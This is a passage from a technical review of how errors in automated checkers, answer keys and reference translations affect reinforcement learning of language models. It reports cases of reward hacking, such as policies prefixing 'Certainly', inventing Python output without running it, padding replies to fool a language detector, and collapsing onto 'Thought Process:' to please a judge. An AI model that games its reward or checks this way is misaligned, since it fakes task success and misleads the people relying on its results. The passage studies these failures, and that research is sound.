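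Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the noisy runs didn't always catch up before training ended. For J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed. The formula gives the average direction of training, but a particular model may still fail.

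### Errors that the policy can learn

A checker that can't handle a final full stop rejects every answer that ends in one, so its errors aren't random and the policy can learn to leave the full stop out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors *systematic*, meaning they depend on some property of the question or the answer. To study these errors, they used sums of long decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They added one error at a time to the correct checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

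| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random rejections or acceptances | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | A long delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
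| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the checker rejected English, the false negative rate started close to 1, so J was close to 0 and the formula for random errors predicts almost no learning. But the rate fell during training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which the checker accepted if the sum was right, and its accuracy then improved. OLMo got past the checker by filling its responses with repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

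Systematic false negatives delayed training without ruining it because the reward is only 0 or 1, so a rejected correct answer scores the same as a wrong one. If a group contains a correct answer in English and another in Chinese, and the checker accepts only one, the update moves the policy toward the accepted language, and its answers are still correct. A translation metric is more dangerous because it can score a worse translation above a better one. Answer checkers do penalize valid alternatives to the reference, but the harm is mostly lost time and unwanted habits. One such habit is answering an English question in Chinese, which makes the reply less useful to the person who asked but doesn't lower measured accuracy. If the checker rejects every correct answer on some topic, however the policy writes it, the policy can't learn that topic.

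Systematic false positives were much worse. When "Certainly" triggered them, the model put it before mostly correct reasoning. Nearly every response then earned full reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. When "python" triggered them, the model wrote Python code and made up the output instead of running it. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct checker.

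A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because the policy learned to over- or underestimate. Real checkers also accept near misses. One that Xin tested accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

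### Comparing code with a human patch

For a bug in a program, the reference is usually a *patch*, the change a human developer made to fix it. The simplest reward measures how closely the policy's patch resembles the human one. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, used this reward because running the code of thousands of real projects is expensive and often impossible. A patch in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise, the reward is a text similarity between 0 and 1, which a standard Python function computes as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two patches.

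Wei and colleagues reward a patch for its similarity to the human patch. Like BLEU, this measure can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If a line in the human patch is `if x > 0:`, the equivalent `if 0 < x:` has a similarity of 0.56, while `if x < 0:`, which reverses the condition, has a similarity of 0.89. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring equivalent solutions.

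Rewarding patches for their similarity to the human patch was still useful. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Given the right files and one attempt, it solved 34.8% of the tasks, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by supervised learning on worked examples. A patch that changes the right lines probably tends to resemble the human patch more than one that changes the wrong lines, even if the details differ. Requiring an exact match worked less well. The model trained that way almost never reproduced a human patch exactly, so its average reward was still about zero at the end of training.

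### Tests written around the human patch

A reference patch can influence the grade of a submitted patch even when the grader only runs tests and never compares the two. SWE-bench grades patches by running tests, which check what the code does and not how it looks. But its tests come from the same change that fixed the bug, and developers wrote them to confirm that one fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

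- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the task didn't mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the task didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests start. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three.

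The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them. The audit found tests that were too strict or too broad in about 75 tasks, or 15% of the full benchmark. The true figure is probably higher, because the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to examine all 500 and flagged 23%. On tasks already known to be good or bad, this method flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones.

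Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unjustified requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only these tests, and 61% passed. Some of the passing patches may be wrong, because a looser test lets more patches through whether or not the original was unfair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. But when the model could leave tests unchanged, it changed none of the unflagged ones and still loosened most of the flagged ones.

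These findings are all about evaluation, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in grading coding agents affect training. If developers used such tests as rewards, a policy that never guessed the name `get_annotation` would get 0 for every correct patch and learn nothing from the task. A policy that had already seen the human patch would have an advantage, because a test tied to the reference can reward remembering it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't specify.

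### What the remedies let through

The easiest remedy is to clean up the text before comparing it. Removing final full stops and line breaks would prevent many of the failures that Xin found, and should rarely make a wrong answer look right.

A language model can recheck answers that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check only those answers, which added 6% to the training compute. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from a benchmark the team built from hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three changed by about a point in either direction. The rules were also known to fail on the training problems, so training on an ordinary collection would probably benefit less.

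A second check of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot reduce false positives. In the example with 1,000 responses, if it accepts 90% of the 120 rejected correct answers and 5% of the 380 rejected wrong ones, the false negative rate falls from 20% to 2% and the false positive rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. J improves from 0.75 to 0.88. This is a good trade if the new errors are random, but it could be a bad one if the 19 newly accepted wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi point out that the small checker's false positive rate is unreported.

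Replacing the rules entirely with a language model is riskier. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on one mathematics test in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. By the formula, J would be 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. In another study they cite, a policy learned to exploit a judge that accepted the opening of an argument without the argument itself, and 94% of the policy's responses became "Thought Process:". Some model-based checkers are more accurate, but a developer needs to measure a checker's false positives on the policy's own responses, both before and during training.

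*Noise correction* leaves the checker alone and adjusts the training signal. If the two error rates are known, the formula for the expected reward can be solved for the true one:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted answer and −0.07 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it computes the advantages, so the correction has to come after that step. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is small. Gupta and Joshi report that one set of corrections improved on a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The method accepts no additional wrong answers, but it doesn't identify which rejections were mistakes,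 and nobody has tested it against false positives that a policy has learned to exploit.

Occasionally using a trusted checker helps against those errors. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker at one step in ten, policies that had stopped improving went on to learn, though more slowly. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the correct checker at every second step. Checking that often may be too expensive when the trusted checker is a person.

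Loosening a code test can let wrong patches through, and tightening it can exclude correct ones. One of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu loosened would accept a wrong file path that contained the right program name. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches that the original tests accept. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), its researchers had to remove or revise new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because these were tied to the behaviour of the human patch. The revised tests still rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete fixes pass.

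## Errors in the reference that the reward passes on

An *inherited error* occurs when the reference is wrong and a candidate that repeats the mistake gets a higher reward than a correct one. This can be worse than a checker that rejects correct answers, which mostly wastes training time.

Suppose the source text in the minister example has the minister resigning on Sunday, but the reference translator wrote "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote". Candidate B, which has Sunday, is now correct. A new candidate that copies the reference word for word, including the wrong day, scores 1.00 on BLEU with one- and two-word sequences, while B scores 0.79. In a GRPO group of three translations identical to B and one copy of the reference, the copy gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct translation gets −0.58.

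If all four candidates were identical to B, they would all score 0.79 and the policy would learn nothing from them. So under most rewards, a policy can inherit a mistake from the reference only if it already makes that mistake sometimes. VeriFree is an exception because it trains the policy to write the reference answer.

A bad answer key can still produce mostly correct rewards, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong key still gets 0, as it should. When the key is wrong, the reward is wrong only if the candidate answer is correct or repeats the key's mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the policy's own most common answer to each question as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Candidates can repeat the key's mistakes more often as training goes on. In another run of this kind, the share of correct rewards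 fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

A wrong weekday in one reference probably teaches the policy little beyond that sentence, but the policy can learn to repeat a mistake that recurs across references. The BBC summaries described earlier, from a dataset called XSum, have a built-in problem of this kind. When a name or figure appears only in an article's removed first sentence, the text that the policy reads doesn't support it. ROUGE still gives credit for that detail, and the policy can earn the credit only by guessing or remembering. Training on many such articles would probably encourage the policy to add unsupported details.

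### How often references are wrong

WMT's raters mark errors in the human reference as well as in the competing systems' translations. Kim and colleagues collected these annotations for nine combinations of year and language pair between 2022 and 2024. The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 18.6%, for English into Spanish in 2024, to 86.7%, for Chinese into English in 2023. The median is 40.5%, although the paper reports it as 31.8%.

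The range partly reflects how strict the raters were, because they also marked the most errors in machine translations for the two language pairs with the highest shares. Many of the errors are trivial. The table shows the median frequency of four kinds of error and how often raters called them major.

| Error in the reference | Per 1,000 segments | Rated major |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and similar noise | 142.9 | 1.1% |
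| Wrong names | 24.1 | 44.0% |
| Added content | 21.7 | 51.5% |
| Untranslated source text | 20.2 | 25.3% |

Only three of the nine sets record errors in names separately, and the figure for names comes from those three. Wrong names and added content each occur about once in 40 to 50 segments, so the mistakes a policy could learn as facts are much rarer than one would expect from the headline range. However, the table leaves out ordinary mistranslations, which account for most of the other major errors.

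In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 reference answers to the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference drops a minus sign, adding 3 and −3 instead of −3 and −3, so it gives the area as 0, with all three points on a line, when the correct area is 3. An answer checker using this reference would reject every correct solution and reward any that dropped the same sign.

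In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They chose BIRD because earlier studies had found many errors in it, so other collections may well have fewer. Gupta and Joshi cite lower error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, which rate individual steps in mathematical solutions.

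An incomplete key lists one valid answer and omits others, so it rejects correct answers without necessarily rewarding a mistake. Incomplete keys seem to be more common than wrong ones in factual question answering. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

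### Planted errors and translation metrics

Kim and colleagues planted errors in human-corrected translations to test how bad references affect metric scores. Their benchmark, REBEAL, covers 705 English segments translated into German, Chinese and Korean, with seven kinds of damage to the reference. Five of the eight metrics tested use the reference. The other three served as a baseline because their scores don't depend on it. The researchers scored the same candidate against the clean reference and then against the damaged one. The table shows the average fall in the candidate's score for the five kinds of damage not covered in the discussion of rewording above. As before, each metric has its own scale.

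| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 19.7 | 0.326 | 8.10 |
| Fragments of the source language | 25.5 | 0.368 | 9.56 |
| An unsupported sentence added | 13.0 | 0.123 | 7.23 |
| Meaning reversed | 5.33 | 0.073 | 1.16 |
| Names swapped | −43.3 (a rise) | 0.060 | 1.18 |

The learned metrics responded least to reversed meanings and swapped names, which change the facts but leave the sentence fluent. They responded strongly to typos, even though typos leave the facts intact.

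Kim and colleagues count it as a success when damaging the reference lowers the score. This standard is questionable for a reward, because the candidate hasn't changed and ideally its score wouldn't either. To test for inherited errors directly, researchers would need to score two candidates against the same damaged reference, one correct and one containing the reference's mistake. REBEAL doesn't include this comparison.

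The row for reversed meanings gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. A correct translation loses about 5 chrF points when the reference has the opposite meaning, and a translation with the same reversal would probably gain about as much. Differences in wording could easily change the score by more than that, so the mistaken translation would have an advantage but would not always score higher.

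The 43-point rise in chrF under swapped names calls for more caution, because replacing a name should normally reduce a correct candidate's overlap with the reference. An example in the paper's appendix suggests that the swap started from a different translation. The clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", meaning roughly "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours". The version with a swapped name, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", begins with a surname that makes no sense there, but the rest of the sentence also differs. If the candidates happened to be closer to that other translation, their scores would rise for reasons unrelated to names.

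The score rose 49.3 points in references with the fewest swapped names and 32.5 in those with the most, which is consistent with the different sentence raising the score and each swap lowering it. The groups contain different segments, so this isn't conclusive. But the figure isn't good evidence that chrF rewards false names, and the learned metrics' results for swapped names may have the same flaw.

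Damaged references had less effect on the ranking of whole systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using both clean and damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed places, probably because the damage lowered every system's score by a similar amount. With swapped names, up to 8 pairs changed places under chrF and up to 3 under the two strongest learned metrics, though the same doubt about how the team made the swaps applies here.

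### Errors that nobody planted

The same team also tested natural errors. WMT's 2024 English-to-German campaign has two human translations of each text, and raters marked errors in both. The team treated one as the candidate and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments in which the candidate had no marked error. The reference also had no marked error in 73 of these segments, but had marked errors in the other 215.

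| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, clean reference | Flawed reference |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CometKiwi-XXL, which doesn't read the reference | 0.34 | 0.27 |

CometKiwi's correlation fell as much as XCOMET's, so XCOMET's drop probably comes from differences between the two groups of segments. chrF's drop is much larger, as one would expect from a metric that follows a flawed reference.

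Natural errors are a better guide to training than planted ones, but this test is weak. It covers one language pair and one candidate translation, and with only 73 segments a correlation of 0.14 can't be distinguished from zero. It is also unclear which human ratings the team used. None of the 288 candidates has a marked error, so they should all have the same MQM score, which would make a correlation impossible to calculate. Oddly, 75% of the references in this subset are flawed, compared with 47.6% for the same reference over the whole test set. The reversal justifies a larger test, but it doesn't establish that real reference errors make chrF scores run counter to human judgement.

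### Judges that see a wrong reference

A language-model judge could in principle notice that a reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with answers to MT-Bench questions and to 160 questions about business and finance. Analysts had labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then gave the judges different references, including some that people had edited to contain a mistake in the same style as the original. They measured agreement with the analysts using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. These results are for questions that GPT-4o could answer:

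| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| For a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The wrong reference was much worse than none, and worse than one for a different question, which a judge can easily recognize as irrelevant. With wrong references, the judges mostly rejected correct answers and rarely accepted incorrect ones. But the experiment shows little about how often judges reward answers that repeat a reference's mistake, because few of the incorrect answers would have contained the exact mistake that the editors planted. Judges sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly.

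*Judging Against the Reference* found much more resistance to false references. The researchers replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones and tested 13 judges. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, even a false one, so low accuracy can mean that fewer reference errors reach the reward. On SciQ, a science question set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. The judges' main error under this scoring was rejecting candidates that matched the false reference, which a good reward should do.

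This protection is unreliable. In the same test, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so it almost always followed the false reference. GPT-4o also followed the reference more often when the false answer was plausible (77.1% accuracy), and real mistakes in references are more likely to be plausible than random. The test also used only false answers that conflicted with the judges' prior beliefs, whereas a judge that can't answer the question itself has no basis for overruling the reference.

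These differences may explain why the two studies disagree. The judges had often learned the answers to the factual questions in training, while many of the finance questions required a calculation. A judge can reject a false name from memory more easily than it can reject a worked solution with one wrong step.

Having the judge write its own reference doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect answer using its own solution as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had answered wrongly. A human reference raised the second figure to 0.80. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that a judge can penalize correct answers when its own reference is wrong. If the policy being trained is the same model as the judge, or a similar one, the reference is likely to contain mistakes that the policy also makes,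 and those are the ones the policy can inherit.

### Training on wrong answer keys

References from a weaker model can still be useful. Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with ones from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Training with a judge that saw these references still led to higher scores than training with a judge that saw none, with 44.4 against 42.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 against 41.7 on Arena-Hard. But the team didn't deliberately add errors or report how many the weaker references contained, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of false references.

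Some experiments have used only wrong references. The best known, *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Shao and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. According to Zhu and Kang, training on wrong answer keys raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by up to 24 points, within 5 points of the gain from correct keys. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards mostly didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models and largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

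The formula for random checker errors predicts the opposite. If every key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so FN is 1 and J = 1 − FP − FN = −FP. J is then negative whenever the policy matches a wrong key, and accuracy should fall.

Shao and colleagues used Qwen's own incorrect answers as keys, counting an answer as incorrect if it didn't match the original key. Zhu and Kang argue that many of these keys were correct. They looked at 20 and found that 8 were. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, used a program and GPT-5 to look for matches, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data. Some correct answers had been marked incorrect because the original key was incomplete, and others because the checker missed that they were equivalent to the key.

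They retrained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct keys, training on truly wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

With one attempt per problem, the policy trained on wrong keys did better than the untrained model, but no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Most of the gain from wrong keys may come from learning the format, which the formula leaves out. With several attempts per problem, the policy trained on wrong keys had a solve rate up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's.

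During training, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. It could therefore earn full reward by repeating its old mistakes.

Repetition can't be the only way wrong keys do harm, though. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the policy should rarely have matched them, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One possible reason is that GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. A single lucky match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87, so a few accidental rewards can cause large updates.

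Real mistakes by human annotators also harmed the trained models. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 database questions from BIRD. The reward compared the result of the policy's query with the result of the reference query. Models trained on the corrected references scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals. Zhu and Kang tested them on a separate set whose errors had already been corrected. A flawed test could have favoured models that learned the same mistakes. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary reference errors damage a policy, although it covers one task and a collection with an unusually high error rate.

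### Why the training results disagree

Gupta and Joshi suggest that wrong keys based on a model's own mistakes do more harm than randomly reversed rewards. That is plausible, but the MATH-500 results are closer than the rival conclusions imply. In the study mentioned earlier, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 4 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, making half the keys wrong lowered the score by a little over 3 points. The models and training algorithms differed, so the comparison is rough.

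Researchers have offered three other explanations for the gains from random rewards:

- GRPO limits the size of each update by *clipping* it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, including a useful one of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
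- Another group found that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. These explanations suggest that some models improve under almost any reward, not that wrong answer keys teach correct mathematics. MATH-500 is therefore a poor test of whether a key is good enough.

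### Finding and correcting wrong references

Changing the training algorithm hasn't helped much. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the reference answers wrong, including a noise correction that used the true error rates. None improved accuracy by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with correct reference answers. The noise correction assumes that errors occur at random, but a wrong reference answer affects the scoring of every response to the same question and rewards a particular mistake.

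Correcting the references works better but takes more work. For the BIRD examples, one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. Having a model write the references and people check them may take less work. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment found no statistically significant difference in kappa between human references and GPT-4o references that people had verified.

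A program can help find the worst cases. Kim and colleagues compared each learned metric's score with that of a similar metric that doesn't use the reference, and treated a large difference as a warning. These warnings were fairly good at detecting references with untranslated fragments or the wrong sentence. XCOMET's warnings were no better than chance at detecting swapped names, although the doubt about how the team made the swaps applies here too.

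Giving judges retrieved facts can correct some of their verdicts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that people judged correct but the references didn't support. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The paper recommends trusting a match with the reference and looking for independent evidence only when the reference doesn't settle the answer. This saves effort when the references are mostly incomplete, but it can't catch an answer that repeats a reference's mistake, because that answer matches the reference and is trusted.

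## Whether the reference sets a ceiling on quality

A reference can be free of mistakes and still be mediocre. The third charge against reference-anchored rewards is that they hold a policy at the level of whoever wrote its references. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward is highest when the candidate matches the reference.
2. Training moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest reward.
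3. For many prompts, some possible answers are better than the reference.
4. Training therefore steers the policy away from those better answers.

### Which rewards peak at the reference

Similarity scores, VeriFree and RLPR all satisfy the first premise, since they give the most reward for reproducing the reference. Suppose the reference translates an English pun literally into German, and the policy produces a German version that is funny. The funny version shares fewer words with the reference, so it scores lower than the literal one.

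An answer key also gives its highest reward to answers that match it, but that does little harm when only one answer is right. The policy can still earn the full reward with a shorter or clearer solution than the key's writer had in mind.

A checklist gives no credit for merits it doesn't list, so once an answer meets every criterion, further merits don't change the reward. Training then doesn't encourage the policy to add another useful point, and doesn't discourage it unless another part of the reward penalizes length or unlisted content. Step 4 therefore follows for similarity scores, but for answer keys and checklists we can conclude only that the reward stops encouraging improvement.

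### Rewards for beating the reference

A reward for beating the reference, like the one in *Echo-N1*, has no peak at the reference, but its graded version flattens as the policy improves. A common formula for the probability that a candidate wins is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the judge's quality score for the candidate minus its score for the reference. The slope of this curve, which is how fast the reward rises as d rises, equals p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the candidate wins half the time and 0.09 when it wins 90% of the time. The same improvement in quality therefore adds about a third as much reward at the higher win rate.

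GRPO mostly cancels this flattening. In an invented example, three candidates early in training have d values of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and three later candidates have 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4.

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.450, 0.500, 0.550 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Late | 0.881, 0.900, 0.917 | 0.015 | −1.26, +0.07, +1.19 |

The later rewards are much closer together, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them almost the same advantages as the earlier ones. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its updates would shrink as the policy improves beyond the reference.

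The division also amplifies noise. Suppose the judge's reported probability varies by about 0.02 between runs. Early in training, that is half the size of the real differences between candidates. Later, it is larger than those differences, and the update mostly follows the judge's random variation. The harm depends on where the noise arises. If it is in the judge's estimate of d itself, the curve flattens the noise along with the real differences, so the noise does not grow relative to them.

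A judge that outputs only "win" or "lose" causes a more serious problem, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every candidate wins. With eight candidates, all of them win in 0.4% of groups at a win rate of 50%, in 43% at 90%, and in 92% at 99%. This creates a kind of ceiling above the reference's quality, which a developer can raise by switching to better references.

The flattening may also help by modestly delaying when a policy starts to exploit its reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the raw score of a preference model called WorldPM, and again on WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply beats a fixed, high-scoring reply. The policy began to exploit the raw score after about 3,000 samples and the win probability after about 4,000. A raw score can keep rising as the policy exaggerates some feature, whereas a probability can't exceed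 1.

### Whether training gets as far as the reference

A policy far below the reference's level can improve a great deal by moving in the direction the second premise describes. Most of the experiments that favour reference-anchored rewards involve such policies, including the BLEU and RLVRR experiments, in which small models learned from references written by people or stronger models. Their gains are not evidence against a ceiling at the level of those writers, because the small models would probably not have reached it.

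The ceiling may also be higher than the level of the individual writer. Suppose many translators contribute references, and each mistranslates a certain technical term 10% of the time, in no consistent way. Over thousands of prompts, the correct term matches the reference 90% of the time, so always using it earns the highest average reward. A policy that learns to do this makes fewer mistakes with the term than any of the translators.

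Averaging can remove faults that differ from one reference to the next, but not habits that most translators share, such as translationese. The argument that references set a ceiling on quality is therefore stronger for shared habits than for irregular faults.

### Whether human references are still the best translations

The third premise is that better answers than the reference exist. This used to matter little in practice for translation, because machines rarely produced such answers. Even then, the usual references were not the best that people could do. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023) developed a method for producing more careful human translations of whole documents, and found them significantly better than standard references.

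WMT's raters score the human reference in the same way as the machine translations, so the yearly results show how it ranks against them. Kim and colleagues compiled its rankings in campaigns that used MQM, a protocol that adds up error points. In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese into English in 2023, where it came 12th of 16. In 2024, it did not come first in any of the three pairs.

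The official report for the same year, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), gives a different impression. According to its summary, the human reference was in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. Its tables show 8, and the reference has the highest score in 5 of those 8. The table below compares the two accounts for the three pairs that appear in both.

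| Language pair, 2024 | Place by MQM score | Official WMT result |
|---|---|---|
| English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | Both in the winning cluster |
| Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | In the winning cluster |
| English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | First, alone in its cluster |

For German and Chinese, the two accounts don't really conflict, because both use MQM ratings. A *cluster* is a group of translations that statistical tests can't divide cleanly into better and worse ones, so a translation can belong to the winning cluster without having the best score. The winning cluster for German contained 13 of the 19 translations. No system beat the higher-scoring German reference or the Chinese reference by a statistically significant margin, but two systems beat the lower-scoring German reference.

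Spanish is the only language pair where the protocols disagree. The official result uses ESA's overall scores, which put the human translation first with 95.3 points, ahead of the best system's 93.4. Under MQM, seven systems beat the human translation, and the best had an average penalty of only 0.12, or roughly one minor error in every eight passages. When translations have so few errors, a few more can move one several places in the ranking. Raters giving an overall score can also reward a translation for reading well, which a count of errors can't do directly. The two protocols also used different raters, so the choice of protocol may not fully explain the disagreement.

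The choice of languages explains most of the remaining difference. In 2024 the reference ranked first in five language pairs, all of which WMT rated with ESA, and Kim and colleagues' count includes only one of those pairs, Spanish. In Icelandic, the human translation led the best system by almost nine points.

### The 2025 results

Human translators looked weaker a year later. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) found that the human translation was in the winning cluster for 6 of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those pairs.

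Part of the change comes from a different mix of languages. In the eight language pairs that appear in both years' human evaluations, the reference was in the winning cluster six times in 2024 and three times in 2025. But WMT also changed how it forms clusters, and the number of these pairs in which the reference had the highest score fell only from four to three. The change is clearer in how low the reference ranked when it lost. It dropped from first to 10th in English–Russian and from third to 11th in English–Chinese.

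The 2025 results also show that MQM does not inherently put human translations at a disadvantage. That year WMT used MQM for two language pairs, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and the human translation had the best score in both.

In 2025, a policy trained to match WMT's references would still have had a better translation to aim for in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, but in Russian and Chinese it would often have got worse by matching them. The references may also be a low standard. The organisers point out that professional translators produce them, but without the level of revision that a published or legally certified translation receives. With the pseudo-references that WMT announced for 2026, the standard for comparison comes partly from machines.

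A ranking of averages also understates how often an answer better than the reference is available. Training compares candidates one prompt at a time, and raters marked errors in many of the references even though the references ranked first overall. A policy of similar ability could easily write something better for those passages.

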